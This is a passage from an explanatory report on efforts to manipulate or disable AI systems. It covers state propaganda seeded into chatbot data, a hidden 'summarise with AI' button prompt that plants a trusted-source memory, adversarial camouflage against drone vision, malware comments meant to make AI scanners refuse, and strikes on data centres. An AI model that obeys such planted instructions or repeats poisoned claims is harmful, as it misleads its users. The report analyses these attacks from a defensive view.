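| Miller, 2026 | Claims from R-FBI | Served the operation's purpose | 16.6% |
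| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with no mainstream coverage | Mentioned the claim without rejecting it outright, or presented it as true | About 70% |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because chatbots usually handle famous falsehoods well, since reliable pages about them are easy to find, and do much worse with obscure ones. Chatbots still cite Pravda itself rarely. According to Centrum.cz, NDR found that they named the network as a source in only two of 30 queries.

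Blocking known propaganda sites may not help much. When GDI stopped Claude from reading 191 such sites, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 in 34 to one in 34. The number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to be sure, but once a claim has spread, a chatbot can still find it on other websites when the original source is blocked.

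### Is the network aimed at chatbots?

DFRLab says the Pravda network is "almost certainly" meant to shape chatbots' answers. It points out that the sites provide maps of their pages, which make the sites easy for automated programs to copy. But any site that wants to appear in search results provides such maps.

The network has other plausible purposes. It republishes content from Russian media whose sites the EU restricts, which gets around sanctions even if chatbots never use the material. According to ISD, the network began in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, so influencing chatbots cannot have been its original purpose. Its huge output may also be meant to impress its funders. Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

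John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016, has made the most direct statement of intent. Sadeghi and Blachez report that he told a conference of Russian officials in Moscow in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard has linked Dougan to about 300 websites, and the EU has sanctioned him. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025) associates him with Storm-1516 and reports that he denies any government ties.

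Dougan's remark shows that at least one pro-Russian propagandist had the idea and presented it to officials. But he does not run the Pravda network, and he had an obvious reason to promise his audience impressive results.

Demos makes a similar case about R-FBI. Miller reports that 98% of the pages in its audit let AI programs copy unlimited text, and that one source appeared on many sites so that it looked like several. A blogger's reply, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that chatbots sometimes go along with leading questions about invented stories but denies that this proves Russia designed the sites for AI. The criticism is fair about the page settings. Making one source look like many is better evidence of intent to deceive, but it would also deceive human readers and search engines.

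### China, Israel and Iran

The best evidence of state influence on training data concerns China and its own media. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages from Chinese state-coordinated news. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

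The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model by giving the older Llama 2 extra training on articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same events had a weaker effect, which suggests that the government's wording mattered, not just the language or subject.

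Commercial chatbots show the same pattern. Waight and colleagues report on their companion website that nine people compared chatbots' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, chatbots' answers were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Differences between languages can have other causes, but together with the training experiment they are strong evidence that state media has influenced chatbots.

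Yet Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. China controls its media to influence its own citizens, and models learned from the result. This is not an attack, because nobody was trying to change the models, but it shows other governments what they might achieve by publishing enough text, particularly in a language with little independent news. In laboratory experiments, a few documents were enough to create a backdoor, but those experiments relied on an unusual trigger. A false claim about a war has to compete with all the other text a model processes about that war.

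China's known covert operation has had less success. Glassbridge, a network of public relations firms that distributes Chinese state media under other names, built sites whose text appears only after a browser runs a program. DFRLab found that Common Crawl, which does not run such programs, had archived empty pages. Common Crawl did capture one press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, which was in a simpler format, and Llama could reproduce it almost word for word.

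The clearest written statement of intent to influence chatbot answers is a 2025 filing with the US Justice Department by Clock Tower X, an American company that registered as a foreign agent working on behalf of Israel. The filing described a campaign against antisemitism, including planned websites and content meant to influence how GPT models frame their answers. Nobody has found a similar document for the Pravda network. However, American law required Clock Tower X to disclose its plans, while Russian contractors in Crimea have no such duty, so the filing does not show that Israel is more active than Russia. It also does not show that the plan worked.

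There is less evidence about Iran. NPR's test included false claims spread by Iran, but it measured how chatbots handled those claims, not whether Iran had written them to shape chatbots' answers.

A government that controls an AI company can also influence the company's chatbot directly. Centrum.cz reports that Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian. This control reaches only people who use a Russian chatbot, so to reach ChatGPT users, Russia has to influence the text that ChatGPT draws on.

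### Companies that want a recommendation

Businesses want chatbots to mention them too. "Generative engine optimisation" means writing and arranging web pages so that AI systems find and cite them, much as search engine optimisation is meant to raise a site in Google's results. Miller says more than 50 companies sell this service and puts the market at about $1 billion in 2025. Most of the work is ordinary marketing, such as answering customers' likely questions clearly.

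Models can also memorise paid text. DFRLab found that Llama had memorised phone numbers and web addresses from press releases that advertisers had circulated through sites linked to Glassbridge. The advertisers probably just wanted publicity, but a company that knew this could deliberately publish text for models to learn.

Microsoft reported in February 2026 that some companies were hiding instructions behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt, which asked for the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stores such memories might then recommend the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation, and the user would have no reason to suspect the button.

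This is prompt injection. It is cheaper and more precise than publishing millions of articles because one click can influence many later answers. A government could use it to make an assistant trust a propaganda site.

### Where persuasion becomes an attack

Writing text to influence chatbots is not in itself an attack, since fact-checkers can do it as deliberately as Dougan does. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search companies and news organisations fill data voids before propagandists do, and NPR reports research suggesting that fact-checking articles greatly improve chatbots' answers once the articles enter the training data.

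Whether a story is false also doesn't determine whether publishing it is an attack on a chatbot. A newspaper that makes an honest mistake may mislead a chatbot without attacking it, and a propagandist can mislead one by carefully selecting true stories.

Deception about the source is a better test. When a foreign ministry publishes its views on its own website, chatbots and their users can take the source into account. If the ministry copies those views to a hundred sites that pose as independent news, it is trying to make one source look like many. The Pravda network does something similar when it repackages sanctioned Russian media under another name, although its pages often credit their sources. It is therefore reasonable to call the network an attempt to deceive whoever reads it, but calling it an attack on AI also requires evidence that its operators intended the material to reach chatbots.

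Hidden instructions are an easier case. The business with the disguised summary button may describe its products truthfully, but it has taken over the user's channel and given the assistant instructions the user never saw.

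## Deceiving machine vision and AI security tools in the war in Ukraine

War gives people one of the strongest reasons to deceive an AI system. Russia and Ukraine both build drones that recognise vehicles and aircraft, so a truck's crew may survive if the software fails to recognise the truck. An army already at war also has little fear of the punishment that restrains other attackers, because it loses little if the enemy learns that it painted a truck to deceive drones.

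Deception can also be cheap. If a truck and its load are worth $100,000 and a coat of striped paint costs $100, the paint pays for itself by saving one truck in a thousand. A commander therefore has good reason to try it without proof that it works, so an army's use of a trick is poor evidence that the trick is effective.

Jamming is one reason drones carry AI. An operator flying a drone by radio loses control when the enemy jams the signal, but a drone that can find its own way to the target may still hit it. ISW, an American institute that follows the war, reports that Russian developers announced mass production of the Tyuvik drone in May 2025. An operator picks the target, and the drone homes in on it. Ukraine's American-made Hornet works similarly. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, the Hornet costs about $6,000, and AI may flag an object for the operator to select. Ukraine has been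 using it in a campaign against Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

### How a weapon recognises its target

Some missiles use image matching, which does not require a trained model. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* describes how Ukraine's Neptune, originally an anti-ship missile, attacks targets on land. Satellite navigation brings the missile to the area, where an infrared camera searches for something that matches a stored picture of the target. Missiles of this type generally abort the attack if they find no match.

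One common way to compare two pictures is to calculate the correlation between them:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the brightness of a point in the stored picture, bᵢ is the brightness of the same point in the camera's view, and ā and b̄ are the averages. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated pictures score about 0.

A simplified example uses a strip of eight points across a parked bomber, where the wing looks bright (1) and the concrete looks dark (0). The stored picture is 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0. If tyres make two of the wing points look like concrete, the camera records 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0, and the match score falls from 1 to 0.58. A missile that needed a score of 0.8 would reject the bomber. Real systems use far more points but have the same weakness.

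Newer drones use learned recognition. Geert De Cubber, a specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that developers give the software a very large number of labelled pictures, and it learns which colours, patterns and textures go with each label. The software can then recognise a truck from a new angle, but it may also depend on details that happen to be common in its training pictures, such as green paint, and fail when they are missing. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls this "brittleness".

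Laboratory examples of the weakness are much more precise than anything soldiers are known to have tried. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish translation of an article in The Economist, describes a plastic turtle made by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017. They had calculated the pattern on its shell to mislead a particular model, which classified the turtle as a rifle. Soldiers who paint their trucks are only hoping that the enemy's model was not trained on anything similar.

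Russia might be able to find better ways to deceive these weapons, because it can study the ones that crash. The War Zone reports that Russia recovered a Storm Shadow, a British-French missile that also uses image matching, in fairly good condition and sent it for analysis. But an improvised layer of old tyres does not seem to be based on such an analysis.

### Tyres and painted aircraft

In August 2023, satellite pictures showed tyres on top of bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone counted at least eight bombers with tyres and thought their most likely purpose was to confuse missiles that find targets by matching images. Its main evidence was the timing. Ukraine had first used the land-attack version of its Neptune missile on 23 August, and Russia had not put tyres on the bombers after earlier raids on the base by simple drones. Russia had also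 painted warships in the Black Sea to break up their outlines at around the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow missiles.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The new Neptune had a claimed range of about 250 miles, so it could not have reached Engels-2 unmodified. Ukraine's drone attacks were also growing that August. *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, a CNN report by Cotovio and Mezzofiore, mentions strikes on bases that housed supersonic bombers, followed by the largest drone assault on Russia up to then. A base commander worried about drones would have had good reason to act in the same weeks.

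Cotovio and Mezzofiore collected other explanations for the tyres. A NATO official believed they were meant to protect against drones but did not know whether they would have any effect. A researcher suggested they might stop fragments from an explosion above the aircraft. The head of a drone manufacturer thought they might reduce the aircraft's heat signature, although it would still be visible to infrared cameras. These explanations are compatible, since a layer of rubber could stop a small fragment and also change how the wing looks to a camera. The tyres also had drawbacks, since crews had to remove them before each flight and they would feed any fire that a small drone started.

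Images of aircraft painted on the ground give the deception theory some support. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) describes outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, beside a real Tu-95 with tyres on it. A naval base had a painted submarine with a false tower. Painted outlines cannot stop fragments, so at least some of the airbase's defences were meant to mislead human or machine observers. But flat outlines might also fool a person studying a blurred satellite picture.

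The best-known support for the theory came from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. At a public discussion in September 2024, Moore said that tyres on an aircraft's wings make the aircraft hard for many computer-vision models to recognise. The War Zone reported this as American confirmation of Russia's purpose. *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* (Oleniak, 2024) also presented Moore's remarks as an explanation of what the Russians intended.

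The transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), does not support either report. Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" but did not mention Russia or anyone's motives in that passage. Moore complained that American models took too long to retrain. If a model takes six months to retrain to recognise tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. The remark is good evidence that tyres confuse some trained models, but weak evidence of why Russia used them. It does not concern missiles like the Neptune, which compare the scene with a stored picture.

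Evidence on whether the tyres saved any aircraft is also weak. Oleniak cites the Ukrainian publication Defense Express, which concluded from Ukraine's hits on tyre-covered bombers at the Olenya base that tyres do not prevent recognition. The hits show that tyres do not reliably protect aircraft, but a weapon can hit an aircraft without recognising it, for example by flying to fixed coordinates.

The largest test came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian air bases with small drones. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) reports that the SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and said AI guided the drones. According to UNITED24 Media, the SBU trained the AI on bombers at a museum in Poltava. Museum aircraft presumably have no tyres on their wings, so tyres at the bases might well have confused the software. But Hromadske's *Ukraine's SBU releases drone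 footage of Spiderweb strikes on Russian strategic aircraft* says human operators shared control with the AI, and does not say whether the aircraft had tyres on them. A human operator can recognise a bomber with tyres on it, so the raid reveals little about what the software would have done alone.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian army trucks with bold black-and-white markings. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one like a zebra and the other with swirling leaf shapes, which covered even the wheels. The markings resemble the "dazzle" paint of the First World War, which made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's speed and direction. A drone pilot does not need these estimates and can steer towards the truck until the drone hits it.

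Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes a Russian military blogger who described the stripes as an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. Another blogger specifically named the Hornet. Bloggers do not speak for the Russian army, but their explanation makes sense because the stripes make a truck much easier for people to see, which would otherwise be a serious mistake.

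Experts disagree about how much the stripes help. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that they may be more effective than many people realise, because a striped truck no longer looks like the pictures in the training data. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher quoted by Modern Ghana, points out that paint does not disguise an engine's heat. Ukrainian drones reportedly use both ordinary and thermal cameras, so the stripes' effect depends partly on which camera the software relies on. One of the Russian bloggers doubted that the stripes would have any effect on modern AI.

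The stripes can help only where software searches without a person watching. The Economist's article in Infobae says that people still fly most combat drones remotely and are unlikely to be fooled. If a person is watching through nine of every ten drones that pass a truck, a one-percentage-point rise in the risk from those drones cancels a nine-point drop in the risk from the rest. Newdick adds that Ukraine could train its drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

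How long a pattern remains useful depends on which side adapts faster. Suppose an army changes its pattern every 30 days, and each pattern works perfectly until the enemy retrains its model and not at all afterwards. The paint would work 23% of the time against an enemy that needed a week to retrain, and all the time against one that needed the six months in Moore's example. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government technology programme, told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia.

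Retraining may require thousands of pictures of the new pattern, according to Humphreys. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may react to a similar design on a civilian vehicle or building. De Cubber similarly says that a model trained to recognise military buses must not start recognising school buses. The Hornets search for targets on roads that soldiers and civilians share, so making the software more tolerant of strange paint may also make it more likely to select the wrong vehicle.

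Both armies have reasons to misrepresent the results. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone commander's claim that the stripes would not prevent strikes at all. He may be right, but he would be unlikely to admit on television that Russia had found a way to hide its trucks. Brave1 says a human always authorises a strike, which would limit the value of the stripes, but this claim also helps it answer critics of autonomous weapons. Loss rates for striped and plain trucks on the same roads would be more useful evidence, but none of these accounts gives them.

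Some Russian drones now have stripes too, presumably to confuse the interceptor drones that Ukraine sends after them.

### Decoys that mainly fool people and radar

Most deception in the war does not involve AI. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy weapons that Russian troops leave in plain view near well-hidden real ones. *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports that they also use mannequins. Such decoys may also fool software.

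The most successful decoys are probably those that Russia sends with its attack drones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes unarmed foam and wooden aircraft with a reflector that makes them look like armed Shahed drones on radar. They reportedly made up half of some attacks and cost less than $10,000 each. Firing a $500,000 missile at one costs the defender at least 50 times the decoy's price. Ukraine responded with a $2,500 interceptor drone, which makes the exchange much less favourable to Russia. The decoys succeed whenever the defender fires at them, whether a person or a computer decides to fire.

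Maurin fought at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and now runs a company that makes decoys, so he has an interest in their success. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench that Ukrainian troops might have lost. Russian soldiers who were listening came out of a bunker within two minutes to check, revealing that they held the trench. Maurin says that the call fooled people, and that he proposes deceiving automated classifiers in a similar way but has not seen it done.

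### Text meant to stop an AI scanner

Defenders also use AI to inspect computer files, and attackers have tried to deceive these tools with text. In August 2026 the Slovak security company ESET reported an attempt by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, against a target in Ukraine. The group wrote a small program that downloads its other malware. In a code comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, the group placed a request for help with something so dangerous that AI models normally refuse to discuss it.

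ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker and classifies it as a very simple prompt injection. A language model that checks the file reads the comment along with the code, and cannot reliably distinguish material it should examine from requests it should answer. If the dangerous request triggers a safety refusal, the model may stop before it reaches the malicious code, which helps the attacker evade detection.

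If the surrounding software records the AI's refusal as "no threat found", the malware gets through, but if it treats the refusal as a warning, the attacker has drawn attention to the file. A request for help with a weapon is also very unusual in a legitimate program, so a simple text search might catch the malware without any AI.

ESET reports the group's aim but no successful evasion. Its discovery of the file does not show whether the evasion worked, since ESET uses many methods besides language models and the target may have used others. Anyone whose scanner let the file through would probably not know.

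The same idea had appeared two months earlier in poisoned Python packages. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of one file that placed a long comment containing false instructions and forbidden material before the malware. According to this assessment, the trick could hinder a careless system that sends the start of a file straight to a language model, but ordinary methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what the program does, would still work.

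Google attributed text of this kind to TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the LiteLLM thefts, but the attribution of the June packages is less certain. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) says researchers linked earlier waves of the campaign to TeamPCP. But the source code of the group's worm leaked on 12 May, and anyone could have used it after that.

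Attackers have tried other ways of interfering with AI scanners. ESET mentions a file in the same campaign containing an instruction for the model to report it as harmless, and a package that repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's working memory before it reached the malicious code.

ESET concludes that no language model should be able to declare code safe on its own, and that further checks must follow when a model gives no answer. The company sells multi-layered protection, so this advice suits its business, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a planted comment makes an AI scanner miss half of all malicious files. If the comment doesn't affect a second check, and that check catches 80% of the files the scanner missed, only 10% of all malicious files get past both. A second language model might help much less, because the same comment could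 make both models refuse.

Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, says in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) that some of the other layers may also be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

Markovic calls UAC-0099 "Russian state hackers", which goes further than ESET's term, "Russia-aligned". UAC-0099 has passed targets to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence. This suggests a close working relationship but does not prove that the Russian government directs UAC-0099.

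### Did they mean to deceive AI?

Painting a truck and adding a comment to malware take little money or effort, and neither requires access to the enemy's model. Success is harder to observe than failure. Reporters can photograph a burnt-out striped truck, and researchers can publish malware they have caught, but a driver who arrives safely does not know whether a drone passed overhead and failed to recognise the truck. Published examples therefore probably make these methods look less effective than they are, while people who use or sell them may exaggerate how well they work.

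A useful test of intent is whether the trick would make sense if only people were watching.

| Trick | Use if no AI were watching | Evidence that AI was the target |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers | May stop fragments or reduce heat | Suggestive timing, but no known Russian explanation |
| Painted aircraft | May fool people who study satellite pictures | Weak |
| Decoy drones | Waste the defender's interceptors | None, since they imitate an armed drone on radar |
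| Striped trucks | Little, because people see them more easily | Russian bloggers' explanations |
| Text in malware | None, because it alerts a human analyst | The text serves no purpose in the program |

The stripes and the planted text are the clearest cases, because whoever used them accepted a greater risk of detection by people to try to deceive a machine. The tyres may also have been meant to deceive machines. But if they were meant for the Neptune, the target was an image-matching system that had not been trained on data, so this would not be evasion of a trained model.

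ESET says UAC-0099's malware also checked for IDA and Wireshark, two ordinary programs that analysts use to study malware and network traffic. The group seems to have tried to deceive the language model because it was one more tool that might expose them, rather than because they wanted to harm AI. The criminals had the same motive, but their poisoned packages could reach any developer who installed them, whereas ESET found UAC-0099's text in an attack on a single target. Neither case required AI research, since anyone who has seen a chatbot refuse a request could think of the idea.

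The text is more valuable to an attacker than the paint because the AI it targets is more widely used. Ukraine can train its drones on its own pictures and keep those pictures secret. But many companies' scanners may rely on the same few commercial models, whose makers train them to refuse similar requests, so an attacker can use one comment against many victims. A developer could offer security companies a model that examines dangerous text without refusing, but would then have to keep criminals from using it.

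## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres, 2026

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers, storage and AI services to other organisations. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February, and Iran was retaliating with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. Unlike deceiving an AI system, destroying the computers that run it requires no knowledge of how the system works, only their location and a weapon that can reach them.

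### What the drones hit

AWS (2026) reported in a public log that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that a strike "in close proximity" to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, also attributes the Bahrain damage to a nearby strike. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, says that drones or missiles struck all three. AWS is probably right, because it could inspect the buildings and had no obvious reason to hide a direct hit in Bahrain while admitting two in the UAE.

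The usual date for the strikes, 1 March, may be right only for the first. According to the log, objects struck a UAE data centre at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time, or 4.30 p.m. in the UAE. RUSI puts the UAE strikes before sunrise, perhaps because it mistook Pacific time for local time. AWS began investigating problems in Bahrain and elsewhere in the UAE about 17 hours later, on the morning of 2 March. The log does not record when drones struck those two places, and they may have struck some time before the power failed.

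The first strike started a fire, and the fire brigade shut off the power, including the generators. Water from firefighting added to the damage at some sites. Kahn reports that the outages affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. *Iran's Stargate Threat* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) says the disruption to banks, payment services and ride-hailing lasted more than 24 hours.

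heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* gives an early count of 25 interrupted AWS services and 34 impaired ones. AWS later listed more than 100 affected services in the UAE alone, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build their own.

### Why the spare sites were not enough

AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into "availability zones". TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that these are separate data centres in one area that back one another up after a local failure, such as a fire or a power cut. The UAE region has three zones. AWS designed its main storage service to survive the complete loss of one zone, and it survived the first strike. Customers who had spread their programs across several zones could keep running them, although some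 had to wait for new computers because demand for the remaining ones was heavy.

The damage to a second zone used up the spare capacity. The storage service began to fail often, and customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, even in the undamaged zone. The website that customers use to manage their machines also failed when many needed it to move their work elsewhere.

This design works well against accidents. Suppose each zone has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, two or more of the three zones will fail on the same day about once in 900 years. Iran damaged two in less than a day because failures caused by a deliberate attack are not independent, as *CyberInsecurity* had warned.

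On 2 March AWS expected recovery to take at least a day, but on 30 April it expected several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) describes this as a permanent loss. In mid-November AWS's status page still listed both regions as disrupted.

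Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. Those with no copy elsewhere bore the loss, and some of them may not have dealt with Amazon directly. MongoDB, which runs databases on AWS, told its customers in a notice of 3 September, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that it could neither move nor restore their databases in Bahrain.

### Threats and further strikes

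The Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" after the first strikes, according to RUSI. The list included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. CSIS, a Washington research organisation, found in March that Iran had expanded its target list to 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to Small Wars Journal.

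Amazon reported a second disruption in Bahrain in late March, which CRN's *AWS Data Center 'Disrupted' By Drones In Middle East* attributes to drones. Around 1 April, Bahrain's Interior Ministry said an Iranian attack had started a fire at a company's facility. Yahoo Finance's *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports* says the attack came a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces, threatened American companies including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026) reports that Iran designated 18 American technology companies as military targets.

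The Guards claimed an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. AWS has said that it lost a second Bahrain zone in April, which took the whole region offline. The timing suggests that the attack caused the loss, but AWS has not publicly connected the two.

On 3 April an Iranian general published a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi in which OpenAI is a partner. Small Wars Journal reports that Iran threatened to attack if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. The video showed a map of the site, whose location was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed the location to Reuters, whose report, carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI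 data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, describes no attack on the site.

On 21 July, after a June agreement to end the war had collapsed and fighting had resumed, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reports that nobody could independently verify the claim and that Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not commented. According to The New Arab, the Guards called the facility the "digital eye" of US Central Command. But AWS had listed its Bahrain region as unavailable since April, so the region was probably of little use to American forces by July.

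AWS's September account of the damage in Bahrain mentions March and April but not July. The July missiles may have missed, or hit buildings that were already out of use. They may also have ended any remaining chance of recovering the data. AWS announced eight weeks later that the data was lost.

### Was AI the target?

Iran gave a military reason for the March strikes. Iran's Fars News Agency, quoted by Kahn, said the Bahrain attack was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. If so, Iran attacked partly to find out what the data centre did. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using any of the sites.

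Iran did have general grounds for suspicion. Amazon holds part of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and RUSI reports that AWS hosts Maven, a US military system made by the software company Palantir. Kahn adds that, according to several news organisations, the US military used Anthropic's Claude on AWS during the war to make intelligence assessments, choose targets and simulate battles.

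These reports do not show that any military AI was running in the damaged buildings. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and Kahn found that outsiders did not know whether the strikes had affected military work. Cloud companies do not publish where each customer's programs run, and can move them between regions. An officer in Bahrain could therefore be using a model that runs on another continent, and a strike on the local data centre would not necessarily stop the model from working.

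The strikes in the UAE were probably deliberate, as RUSI argues, because Iran's drones had hit other Gulf targets fairly precisely. Accidental direct hits on two of one company's facilities would also be a remarkable coincidence. The Bahrain case is less certain because the drone landed near the data centre. Iran may have aimed at the centre and missed, or claimed an accident as a success.

However, a deliberate strike on a data centre is not necessarily a strike on AI. Bedrock and SageMaker were only two of the many services that failed, and the Iranian statements about the March strikes concern military support in general. Data centres were also a tiny part of Iran's campaign. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute, reports that Iran had launched 5,208 drones by 6 May, of which 253 got through. The three that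 damaged Amazon's sites in early March were about 1% of the drones that got through.

RUSI suggests three compatible motives: inflicting losses on the United States and its Gulf allies, weakening or learning about military systems, and disrupting ordinary life. The first fits the evidence best. The Guards described the July strike as a response to an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Exame's *Irã diz ter destruído o principal centro de dados da Amazon* (2026). That suggests they wanted to hit something valuable in return, whether or not it ran AI.

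The threat to Stargate comes closest to a threat against AI itself, because the site exists to run AI. But the threat was conditional and served to protect Iran's power plants, and threatening an oil refinery might have worked just as well. The site is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. If a missile hits Stargate, it may be hard to tell whether Iran was aiming at the site or the base.

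Iran's knowledge of its targets also matters legally. RUSI says the laws of war protect a data centre that serves only civilians. An army may attack one that also serves the military only if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. If Iran did not know what the data centres were running, it could hardly have weighed the two.

### Did the strikes put investors off?

Soliman argues that the strikes failed. On this view, Iran wanted to make investors doubt that the Gulf was safe, but the region still has cheap energy, governments with money to invest, and a good location for serving users in South Asia and East Africa. Soliman's best evidence is that Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

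Stargate UAE has also gone ahead. In September, The Straits Times reported that the first 200 megawatts of an eventual gigawatt were still due to start operating in 2026. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported good progress.

But Reuters, citing six anonymous sources, says in the same report that the UAE is redesigning the rest of the project. The original plan was to put five gigawatts of computing on one 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials now expect to spread most of it around the country and are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, drone interceptors and jamming equipment. They may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how much this would cost or whether it would delay the project.

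Analysts quoted by The New Arab predicted roughly this outcome, with higher insurance premiums, more expensive financing and more dispersed sites, but no mass withdrawal. Soliman had also recommended dispersal in May, so the two sides disagree more about what Iran was trying to achieve than about what would happen. The strikes have not stopped the Gulf's AI projects so far but have probably made them more expensive, so whether they succeeded depends on which of these Iran wanted.

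The investment evidence has gaps. Companies that had committed billions before the war had strong reasons to continue, and companies rarely announce that they have decided not to build a data centre. Soliman wrote that American cloud companies had mostly said nothing about their plans and that some were waiting to see what happened. That was two months before the reported July strike and four months before AWS declared the data lost.

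AWS says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE, but for Bahrain it promises only long-term support for customers and another update in early 2027. This suggests Amazon is more hesitant about Bahrain, where Iran's attacks took the whole AWS region offline, though it falls well short of a withdrawal.

### Cheap drones and large sites

The drones probably cost Iran far less than the damage cost Amazon. Yahoo Finance's *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers* cites a Forbes report that Amazon gave customers credits worth about $150 million and that insurance did not cover the damage. That figure excludes the cost of new buildings and servers, and the losses of customers whose businesses stopped.

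On Soliman's figures, about one drone in 20 got through, so three successful strikes would have taken about 60 drones. At an assumed price of $50,000 each, they would have cost $3 million, a fiftieth of what Amazon gave away in credits. The drones would have had to cost $2.5 million each to match the credits.

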